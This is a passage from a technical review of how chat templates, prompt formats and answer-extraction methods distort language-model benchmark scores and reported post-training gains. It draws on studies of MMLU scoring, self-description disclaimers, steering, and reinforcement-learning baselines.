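Such a cell makes the arithmetic misleading. If S(base, chat) is zero because the output is unreadable, S(post, chat) − S(base, chat) attributes the post-trained model's whole score to post-training, including what the base model could already do with a raw prompt. The interaction will also be large, though it would mostly reflect untrained token vectors. Dropping the unreadable cases, as the filter on decision words does, only partly solves this. The 5.3:1 ratio then covers only base models that gave readable output with a template they may never have seen, and those could be the ones with the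 most chat data in pretraining.

Raw prompts can fail as well. Shapira and colleagues tried 14 wordings, four of which left too few valid pairs to analyse. When they replaced the unfinished data record with a plain "Answer:", base models' probability on the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%. A prompt can therefore be in a base model's "native format" and still fail, so a researcher has to find one that works before comparing weights. Reporting the share of usable answers in each cell lets readers see whether a difference in scores is a difference in ability.

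### How a model describes itself

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) used three of the four conditions, omitting the base model with a template. It covers eight pairs of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered ten questions about itself, ten times each, along with other kinds of prompt. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether each reply contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") and whether it claimed experience ("I feel", "I wonder"). It also rated how strongly the reply referred to the model itself, from 0 to 2.

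| Measure, on questions about the model itself | Base, raw prompt | Post-trained, raw prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Replies that claim experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Strength of self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

On raw prompts, switching from base to post-trained weights raised the disclaimer rate by 24 points. Adding the template raised it by another 17 and nearly eliminated claims of experience. The template moved the two rates in opposite directions in all eight models. The base models weren't tested with the template, so we can't tell whether it would have raised their disclaimer rate too.

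With the template, models talk about themselves more, which may explain part of the effect that Maczan describes as a switch between two voices. Dividing the disclaimer rate by the self-reference score gives about 0.28 in both formats, so the extra disclaimers are roughly what one would expect from the increase in self-reference. This adjustment is crude because the score is a rating rather than a count. Greater self-reference also can't explain why claims of experience fall from 15% to 1%, which is the better evidence for a change of voice. However, the judge's labels for these claims have less support, because a check against 87 hand-labelled replies gave agreement figures only for self-reference and disclaimers.

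The study then tested whether changing the activations could reproduce the template's effect. For three of the models, Maczan took the average activation at a middle layer when the model was disclaiming and subtracted the average from when it was not, which gave a direction in activation space. Adding a multiple of this direction at every generated token, a method called steering, should make disclaimers more frequent, and subtracting it should make them rarer.

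| Disclaimer rate | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | 28% | 33% | 52% |
| Raw prompt, direction added | 50% | 53% | 75% |
| Template | 40% | 52% | 75% |
| Template, direction added | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Template, direction subtracted | 30% | 25% | 65% |

Adding the direction on a raw prompt raised the disclaimer rate in all three models to at least the rate they have with the template, so the direction is sufficient to produce disclaimers. Maczan draws the stronger conclusion that the template works internally like adding a fixed vector. If so, subtracting the vector from a templated run should restore the behaviour seen on raw prompts. Disclaimers fell to about the raw-prompt rate in Qwen and Llama but not in Gemma, and the claims of experience mostly didn't return. The template must therefore do more than add this one direction.

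The control, a random direction of the same length, had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 points. Subtracting the real direction lowered it by only 10 points, so for Qwen only the increase after adding the direction is informative. At half the chosen steering strength, the disclaimer rate hardly rose, and at one and a half times that strength, 15% of the replies were incoherent.

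Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give more reason for caution about steering results. They steered Qwen3-1.7B, always inside its chat template, along a direction they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" from the texts that activated it most. Without steering, the disclaimer rate was 87.5%. Strong steering in the positive direction, which the label suggests should produce more disclaimers, reduced the rate to zero. At an intermediate strength the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. Steering along random directions also had an effect, reducing the variety of words by about a third. A steering result at one strength in three models is therefore weak evidence about how the template produces disclaimers. The measured difference between the two formats doesn't depend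 on the steering test, and it is enough to show that a study of models' self-reports has to state which format it used.

### Mathematics with and without the template

A template can also lower scores. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, study whether models solve more problems when some layers are skipped or run twice. To choose a prompt, they gave six models 200 mathematics questions with and without a chat template. Both versions had the same wording, with an instruction to output only a boxed answer, a worked example ("What is 1+1?") and then the problem. Each reply could be at most 50 tokens.

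| Model | Without template | With template | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | −7.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% | −15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | −18.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | −39.0 |

All six scores fall, but the two smallest drops are one question and four questions out of 200. Li (2026) uses a standard bound in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* to show that 185 independent yes-or-no results are enough to estimate a rate to within 10 points with 95% confidence, and 738 are enough to estimate it to within 5. The bound is conservative, and comparing two formats on the same questions can be more precise. Still, the test provides useful evidence about the three or four large drops but little about the others.

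The large drops probably reflect the form of the answers more than mathematical ability. Without a template, the model continues directly from "Answer:" at the end of the prompt. With the template, "Answer:" is part of the user's message, and the model starts a new reply after the assistant header. If it begins by reasoning, it will often run out of tokens before it gives a boxed answer. The token limit alone can cause differences this large. On the second-hardest group of questions, Qwen3-32B without a template scored 16.6% with a limit of 50 tokens and 70.6% with a limit of 1,024.

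Another comparison by Westerhoff and colleagues helps show which part of the template matters. They kept the template, used a shorter instruction, and either let the model start its own reply or wrote the start for it. When they wrote the start, every reply contained a boxed answer.

| Model, always with the template | Accuracy, model starts the reply | Replies without a box | Accuracy, start supplied |
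|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 2.0% | 89.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.1% | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.1% | 91.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.2% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 19.3% |

Accuracy rose in the four models that had often left out the box, and hardly changed in the two that had not. The role labels and special tokens before the question were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how the reply began. This fits the earlier finding that base and post-trained models differ most in the first tokens of a reply.

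The position of the worked example also matters. When Westerhoff and colleagues presented it as an earlier exchange, with the question in a user turn and the answer in an assistant turn, Qwen3-32B scored 51.4% inside the template. With their prompt without a template, which included the same example, it scored 34.8% on that larger set of questions. The two prompts differ in wording and in the program that graded them, so this isn't a clean test of the template, but it does show that a prompt written as one block of text can put a template at a disadvantage. The drop in all six models was measured with one wording and a 50-token limit, so it is poor grounds for running chat models without their templates in general.

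### Tracing a model's ancestry

A post-trained model's native format may be the wrong choice for some purposes. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting whether one model was made from another. The method sends each model 600 prompts, converts every response into a vector representing its meaning, and compresses the vectors into one short code per model. A classifier then uses two models' codes to predict whether the models are related. The test data, taken from a collection of 305 models, consist of 83 related pairs and 83 random pairs.

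Wu and colleagues ran the method on instruction-tuned models with and without chat templates, and always gave base models raw prompts. Leaving the template out raised accuracy with each of the three programs they used to produce the vectors, from 91.9% to 93.0%, from 93.2% to 95.8%, and from 93.4% to 94.5%. They suggest that the comparison is more direct when both kinds of model continue a text. This is plausible because a shared assistant style could hide differences between families and make a post-trained model look less like its own base.

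The gain is too small to establish this. Accuracy varied by about 5 points between repetitions with different random splits, and each test set held only about 33 pairs, so a single pair changes accuracy by about 3 points. The better conclusion is that the method works about equally well in both formats. It also reached 94.9% accuracy on prompts made of random words, so it doesn't seem to need inputs that are normal for any of the models.

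### Changing the system message

Tests of the template often change the system prompt too. In the mathematics comparison by Westerhoff and colleagues, the templated condition also added a system message for the two Qwen2.5 models and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. For those three models, the drop could come from the message, the template or both. A cleaner test of the system message keeps the template and weights fixed and changes only the message's wording.

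Shapira and colleagues did this for the bargaining and negotiation games with eight alternative messages. Three changed the model's task to predicting what a participant had decided, judging as an outside observer, or taking the other player's side. Five described a person: one with no experience, an expert in behavioural economics, one who values fairness, one who maximises personal gain, and one who follows gut feeling. Both models in a pair received the same message, each in its own format.

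| System message | Base wins | Post-trained wins | Share won by base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 101 | 5 | 95% |
| Predict a participant's decision | 105 | 3 | 97% |
| Outside observer | 92 | 5 | 95% |
| Other player's side | 99 | 2 | 98% |
| No experience | 104 | 5 | 95% |
| Expert | 101 | 5 | 95% |
| Values fairness | 98 | 4 | 96% |
| Maximises personal gain | 100 | 6 | 94% |
| Gut feeling | 102 | 4 | 96% |

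None of the eight messages closed the gap, not even a direct request to predict a participant's decision or a description of a selfish player. This is evidence against the idea that post-trained models predict badly only because the standard message casts them as a player, and that a better instruction would fix the problem.

The counts don't show how much any message changed a model's predictions. A message could raise or lower both models' correlations by the same amount and leave the number of wins unchanged. To measure a system message's effect, a researcher would have to compare one model's correlations on the same decisions under two messages. The filters also hide some of the sensitivity to wording. In the persuasion game, no valid pairs remained under any of the alternative prompts. In the other two games, swapping the order of "accept" and "reject" in the instructions cut the number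 of valid comparisons from 106 to 62.

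## How the template changes multiple-choice scores

Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them. The best-known set, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), covers 57 academic and professional subjects with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers use two main scoring paths for these questions, where a scoring path is the procedure that turns a model's output or token probabilities into a score. A chat template can greatly lower the score on one path while hardly affecting the other.

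### Two scoring paths

The first path compares the probabilities of the answer options. A program builds a prompt x from the question, the lettered options and usually the cue "Answer:". It then appends each option y in turn and reads the probability that the model gives each of the option's tokens. The option's score is its log-likelihood:

log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The highest-scoring option counts as the model's answer, although the model hasn't written anything. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of knowledge about Arabic and Islamic culture, scores only the option letters, so the length of an option's text can't bias the result. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, corrects for length by dividing each option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens. This can change the answer. Suppose a one-token option has a log-likelihood of −2 and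 a four-token option has −3.2. The short option has the higher total, but the long one wins after the division because its average is −0.8 per token.

On the second path, the model generates a reply until it reaches a stop sequence, a filter extracts the answer, and a scorer compares it with the correct one (lm-evaluation-harness, *Concepts & Architecture*). This path doesn't need access to probabilities, but the model has to finish its answer and the filter has to find it.

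Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters suits base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that these models follow instructions so poorly that their free continuations are hard to interpret. But if a raw prompt ends with "Answer:", a letter is a natural next token, and the score doesn't depend on what the model would have written afterwards.

### When the reply starts with something else

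Inside a chat template, the scorer looks for the answer letter after the assistant header instead of directly after "Answer:". A post-trained model may start its reply with "The", "Sure" or a refusal. Suppose it gives "The" a probability of 0.95 and the letters A to D probabilities of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. The scorer compares only the four letters, so it records A as the answer, even though the letters together have only 1% of the probability.

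Even when a model puts little probability on the answer letters, their ranking may still be informative, so the score isn't always invalid. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid letter for only 9.5% of questions, yet choosing the highest-ranked letter gave 63.1% accuracy. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% by the same method. When they started the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", Llama rose to 68.4% and Gemma to 72.1%. Gemma's low initial score was therefore mostly due to the position at which they scored its answer, rather than a lack of knowledge. A supplied opening can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the older Gemma-7B, which fell from 77.5% to 64.3%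 on a test of moral decisions.

When the ranking carries no information about the question, the model's preference for certain letters may decide the result. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured such preferences by rotating the options so that each appeared once at every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes during the rotation. A model that always picked A would have a flip rate of 100% and, with four options, an accuracy of 25% over the full rotation. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.95. Rotating the options is therefore a useful check when a score is suspiciously close to chance.

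The two paths can give similar accuracy even when they record different answers. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) told models to give only a single letter, then compared the most probable letter at the first position with the answer in the written reply. For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions, but accuracy differed by about 6 points (34.9% against 41.0%). For Mistral 7B v0.2, they differed on 10.2% of questions and accuracy was almost the same.

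A model's written reply isn't always the better guide to what it knows. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed the subject completely when scored on its written replies. Ranking the answer letters still produced a choice for each question. The refusals are relevant to what users will see, but they are weak evidence about whether the model could have answered.

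### One checkpoint, four set-ups

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) gives the clearest example of an incompatible template and scoring path. Verma scored one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) of Qwen3-14B in four ways on the same sample of 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Prompt | Scoring path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no worked examples | Generate a reply and extract the letter | 77.2% |
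| Chat template, five worked examples | Generate a reply and extract the letter | 75.2% |
| Raw prompt, five worked examples | Compare the options' log-likelihoods | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Compare the letters at the first position after the template | 21.1% |

The first three scores are within 2 points of each other, while the last is 56 points below the best and slightly below chance. The template works well with generation, and comparing log-likelihoods works well with a raw prompt, so neither alone explains the low score. The score fell when Verma looked for the letter at a position where the templated model did not reliably write it. This interaction is between format and scoring path, with the weights held constant, whereas the one in the four-cell design was between format and weights.

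Verma then compared generation with log-likelihood scoring with the template applied on two other models. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. No fixed correction can therefore repair the log-likelihood scores. Adding 56 points would be about right for Qwen3-14B but would overstate Mistral-7B's score by about 54. Verma planned to use 500 questions for these replications. On that many, 1.6 points is eight questions, so Mistral-7B's gap may be noise.

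Verma did not isolate the cause but lists several candidates: where the template places the answer, how the tokenizer splits the letters, how well the option probabilities are calibrated, and post-training. Qwen3's reasoning block could also be responsible. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes adding an empty reasoning block for Qwen3, or a channel header for gpt-oss, so that the model answers directly. If Verma's prompt had no such block, Qwen3-14B may have been about to start reasoning at the position where its answer was scored. That would fit the much smaller gaps for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have no reasoning block, but Verma didn't test this explanation.

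Generation can fail just as badly if the program that extracts the answers doesn't suit the replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) report this fault in their own program in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, five small models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% on ordinary prompts, but between 9.8% and 19.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The program looked for the correct letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, and changing the program recovered most of the loss. Verma scored one fixed set of replies to mathematics problems at 90.4%, 87.9% or 54.6%, depending on the extraction rule. The score of about 76% for Qwen3-14B is therefore credible mainly because three different set-ups agree on it, rather than because generation is inherently more reliable.

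### What lm-evaluation-harness changes

Many researchers run benchmarks with EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which supports both scoring paths. Its template option is off by default, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *entry points*, so a chat model receives a raw prompt unless the researcher switches the option on. For a typical multiple-choice task with five worked examples, the option has these effects:

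| Part of the test | Template option off | Template option on |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | Raw text ending in "Answer:" | The same text inside a user message |
| Worked examples | Text above the question | Five earlier exchanges between user and assistant |
| Where the scored answer begins | After "Answer:" | After the assistant header |
| What the program scores for option B | A space followed by "B" | "B" without a space |

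The harness leaves out the space deliberately. It normally joins the prompt and the candidate answer with a delimiter, which is a space by default. *Chat Template Delimiter Handling Update* explains that this suited base models, but that chat templates handle spacing themselves, so the harness now uses an empty delimiter when the chat-template option is on. The space can matter because a tokenizer may have separate tokens for "B" with and without a space before it. If the scorer uses the wrong one, it measures the probability of a token that the model would rarely write there. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), which also scores letters after a chat template, combines the probabilities of both versions.

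By default, lm-evaluation-harness turns worked examples into separate turns, though researchers can disable this, according to its *CLI Reference*. The earlier assistant turns then consist of bare letters, which should make the next reply more likely to start with a letter than it would be without examples. The order of the examples can also affect the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Five orders on one model can't show how large the effect usually is, but a score with worked examples is hard to reproduce unless the researcher reports their order.

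None of these changes guarantees that the model will start its reply with the answer. The harness's guide to chat templates therefore describes an optional prefix, such as "The answer is:", which the program places after the assistant header. Cappelletti and colleagues tested essentially the same remedy. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) uses a similar method for Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched off. The program supplies the start of a structured reply, up to the answer field, and scores the options there. On one task, this method and the model's written reply selected the same option for every conversation. This is weak evidence that the two methods generally agree, because the model chose the same one of two options nearly every time.

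Wrapping an old prompt in a template doesn't necessarily make it a normal input for a chat model. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises the harness's chat version of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for putting "Let's think step by step" in both the user's message and the assistant's answer. Qwen models should reason between their own special markers, which that format doesn't allow. The suite's developers rewrote every task to resemble a real conversation. This makes the test more like ordinary use, but makes its scores harder to compare with those from the standard tasks.

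### Likelihood ranking and prompting across model sizes

In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing 95 models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 questions from ten datasets. In the prompted test, the models answered with a letter, inside their chat template if they had one. For the other test, Bondielli and colleagues used a language model to turn each option into a statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option, and counted the statement with the lowest perplexity as the tested model's choice.

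Accuracy from ranking statements rose slowly with model size, and instruction tuning hardly changed it. Prompted accuracy rose steeply, from often below ranking accuracy in small models to well above it in large ones. It overtook ranking accuracy at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

Ranking statements differs from the first scoring path described above because the model never sees the options side by side. Bondielli and colleagues tested the usual method separately on 51 models, scoring each option after the question and the full list of options. Accuracy rose with model size at about the same rate as in the prompted test, and the slopes didn't differ significantly (p = 0.58). But the two paths aren't interchangeable, since the correlation between their scores was only 0.54. This control also used the base models' wording throughout, an unfinished sentence that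 leads directly to the answer letter, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a program scores the letter at the start of a chat reply.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves a model's ability to turn its preferences into an explicit choice, and does less to change the preferences themselves. The flat results for statements support this, but part of the steep rise in prompted accuracy may reflect better compliance with the format. The models had at most 15 tokens to reply, and a reply with more than one answer counted as an error.

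### Identical prompts or native formats

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, originally gave every model the same prompts. A user who asked about this in the discussion *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?* was told that it made the results as reproducible as possible. A commenter then objected that leaving out the tags used in fine-tuning might be unfair to chat models, and was told that this was a known limitation.

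Using identical prompts is reasonable when the aim is to compare weights. Base models can be included, the text doesn't vary with the template, and comparing log-likelihoods avoids errors in extracting answers. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) uses both raw prompts and chat templates to compare fine-tuning methods. It scores every checkpoint on MMLU by log-likelihood with a raw prompt, and uses the chat template for a test of instruction-following. But the same text is not an equally normal input for every model. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate output until the researchers restored its start token, which the evaluation program leaves out by default.

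Native formats are better for measuring how well an assistant answers in the form people use. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of regional knowledge, gives each model its own template and extracts the answer from a tag in the reply. Its developers chose this partly because several commercial models don't provide log-probabilities. They concede that the score may mix knowledge with instruction-following, but consider putting an answer in a tag a minimal requirement for a modern model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* describes a similar approach as current practice for post-trained models. The prompt contains no worked examples, and the model generates an answer letter at temperature 0, which means it always picks the most probable token.

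Identical prompts show how two sets of weights respond to the same text, while native formats show how well two complete systems perform. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* mixes the two approaches by ranking log-likelihoods for open models and extracting generated answers from closed ones. Its comparisons between open and closed models don't cleanly measure either thing, because a gap could come from the difference in scoring methods.

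For Qwen3-14B, Verma's raw prompt and chat template gave nearly the same accuracy when each was scored with a suitable method. For this model, the choice of format mattered far less than scoring the position where the answer appears. To compare a base model with its post-trained version, a researcher can score both on the same raw prompt, then separately report the post-trained model's accuracy in its native format. Before running either full test, the researcher should read a small sample of replies to check that the program is scoring the answers the models give.

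## Measuring how much post-training improved a model

Developers usually show what post-training achieved by giving a model's score before and after it. The difference overstates the improvement if the "before" score comes from a format the base model handles badly. Suppose a developer tests the base model in format f and the post-trained model in format g, and let f* be the format in which the base model does best. Then

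S(post, g) − S(base, f) = [S(post, g) − S(base, f*)] + [S(base, f*) − S(base, f)]

The first bracket is the improvement over the base model with its best prompt format. The second is what the developer could have gained by changing only the base model's prompt. It can't be negative, so a poor choice of f always inflates the reported gain. Nobody can try every format, so researchers can only put a lower limit on the second bracket.

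### One base model in several formats

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the second bracket can be very large. They tested two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks, using three prompt formats. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, describes in ordinary words a user and an assistant who puts the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. The Qwen template uses Qwen's chat markers and a system message that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The third format was the bare question. They also list scores for the customary prompt with four worked examples.

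| Format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Both models did best with the bare question. The format also changed which model scored higher. With the R1 template, the smaller model solved some problems and the larger one solved almost none.

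Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with reinforcement learning in each of the three formats. Given a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached an average of about 40%. The apparent gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with the bare question, even though all three runs started from the same weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that a template can destroy a model's ability before reinforcement learning rebuilds it. "Destroy" is too strong, because the ability returns when the template is removed, but their warning about large reported gains is sound.

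Results from different sets of training questions support the same reading. With the Qwen template, the model's final score was highest after training on GSM8K, whose school problems are much easier than most of the test problems. They are unlikely to have taught the model much competition mathematics, so most of the rise probably came from ability it already had. With the R1 template, where the mismatch was larger, training on too narrow a set of questions led to a lower score.

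### Chat data in pretraining

To find out why the bare question worked so well, Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template. GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as an answer or a continuation of the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model.

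Liu and colleagues point out that Alibaba included question-answer pairs from a chat model in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data. If Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer, the pretraining loss covered both, and each text began with a bare question. The model would then already behave like one that had gone through supervised fine-tuning when prompted without a template. The scores in the table don't directly test this hypothesis.

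A model that had memorised test problems could also do better with the bare question, because a problem copied from a web page would probably have its solution right below it in the training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training rewards, cites evidence of such contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Contamination and question-answer training could both have contributed, and Liu and colleagues' scores can't separate their effects.

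Under either explanation, the label "base" again doesn't reliably show what text the developer trained the model on, and much of the apparent gain from post-training Qwen2.5-Math may come from recovering behaviour the model had already learned in pretraining. Researchers therefore can't assume that a gain measured on Qwen2.5-Math will recur on another base model.

### The same outputs scored twice

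A program that misses correct answers, as Karmakar and Chatterjee's did, can also inflate a reported gain if it misses more of them from the base model than from the trained model. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect on models whose reinforcement learning was mainly on mathematics. Such models typically learn to put the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and many answer extractors look for that box first.

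Lyu had base models and their trained successors answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, then scored the stored outputs in two ways. One score came from extractors copied from public code. The other came from a single fixed extractor that Lyu wrote, which accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text, for example after "the answer is". If it finds no answer, it marks the question wrong for either model. With h for a public extractor and ω for the fixed one, the two gains are

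g_rep = acc(RL, h) − acc(base, h)

g_fix = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω)

The format gain is D = g_rep − g_fix, and the format share is D/g_rep. Both gains are computed from the same outputs, so D can come only from how the two extractors parse them.

One ARC-Challenge question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the post-trained version from a release called SimpleRL-Zoo put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the second as correct. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain from post-training was 30.6 points when measured with this extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, came from the change in answer format. Other scoring programs gave very different figures for the same outputs.

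| Extractor | Where it looks for the answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line with "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code | A box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a clearly stated answer | +9.8 |
| Two extractors that read only boxes | The last box | +30.6 |

The fixed extractor probably overstates the improvement in this example. Qwen's code found 43 correct answers from the base model that the fixed extractor missed, mostly because the model had written out a whole option on its own line. Counting those answers would add 8.6 points to the base model's score. When language models read each model's replies to a sample of 80 questions, they judged both sets to be 90% accurate. The true gain on ARC-Challenge may therefore be close to zero.

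### How far the format gain extends

Lyu pooled the results by dividing the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains, so a comparison with little reported gain has little weight. The main result covers 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7B models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor, so the pooled format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

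The base models had usually stated their answers in the text. Of the outputs that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' and 58.3% of the trained models' contained a box. Moving a letter into a box takes only a few tokens, which is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning changes few positions in a reply. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both kinds of model boxed nearly all their answers, extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. The 82% figure is therefore no reason to dismiss gains on mathematics.

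To check the fixed extractor, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown which model had written them or what the correct answer was. A third model settled disagreements, and no person has read the responses. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, the models chose the same letter 98.6% of the time. They also found answers it had missed, and these were more often correct for the trained models, which lowered the format share to 77%. Lyu computed this figure after seeing the readings. The version of the check that Lyu had specified in advance gave 80%, but counted as inconclusive under its own rules because the interval around the difference was too wide. Both estimates attribute most of the reported gain to format.

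The 82% share also depends on which comparisons are pooled. Lyu pooled only those with a clearly positive reported gain, which favours cases where the public extractor happened to miss many of the base model's answers. Pooling every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the share to 75%. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 86% when it didn't. All four pairs come from related releases, and the three Qwen pairs contribute 98.5% of the reported gain, so the narrow interval around 82% doesn't cover variation between model families.

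The result did not hold for a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained successor, the format share was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The 32B base model already boxed 99.2% of its multiple-choice answers when the prompt asked for a box, and the trained model boxed only 14.8% of its answers when the prompt didn't ask for one, so there was little difference in format for an extractor to misread. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the finding to models of 7B and below. This pair also differs in training recipe and developer, so size may not be the reason.

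A fixed extractor can also fail. In a small trial with Llama 3.1 8B, training moved the answers to places that Lyu's extractor doesn't cover, so the measured score fell by 19 points. Among replies with an extractable answer, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model. In another trial, with a different prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the format share was only 31%. The base model had given no extractable answer in 45% of its outputs, so much of the gain came from giving one at all. Lyu's formula counts that as a gain in answers, although a better prompt might have had the same effect.

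Lyu generated all these outputs with new prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers don't use them for. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how much any published gain is inflated. But Lyu found that 13 of 17 multiple-choice results from recent releases relied on extracting answers from generated text, so those results could have the same fault. Only one came from comparing the likelihoods of the options, which involves no extraction.

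One published result fits the pattern. SimpleRL-Zoo reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score from 38.0% to 56.6%. With the fixed extractor and a prompt that asked for a boxed answer, Lyu measured 53.6% for the base model and 57.4% for the trained one. The two evaluations differ by 15.6 points on the base model but only 0.8 on the trained model. They used different questions, prompts and sampling settings, so this comparison can't identify the cause of the larger gap.

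### Disputed baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) had already questioned such baselines in the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared the base-model scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with scores from Qwen's own releases or a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers reported base-model scores so far below these that the real size of the improvement was unclear. Sometimes the trained model scored lower than its own base model had in the better measurement. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the papers used unsuitable answer formats, weak parsing, poor sampling temperatures, different token limits or no worked examples.

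In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Graphcore Research's summary, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the model's base score as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% according to the critics. With the critics' baseline, the gains shrink to about 6 points for random rewards and 14 for rewarding correct answers.

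This subtraction is only a rough check, because it compares a base model in one set-up with a trained model in another, and a better set-up might also raise the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rescore the trained models, so their essay gives reason to doubt the reported gains but does not show how large the real gains are. They asked researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs, which would let others compare both models in the same set-up.

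*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's follow-up to its original post, maintains that the team's results were robust across several prompts. It also reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the base model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, like the training gains, the placeholder text raised the score almost as much as training on random rewards did. This supports the critics' point about weak baselines, although the team presented it as another oddity of the model.

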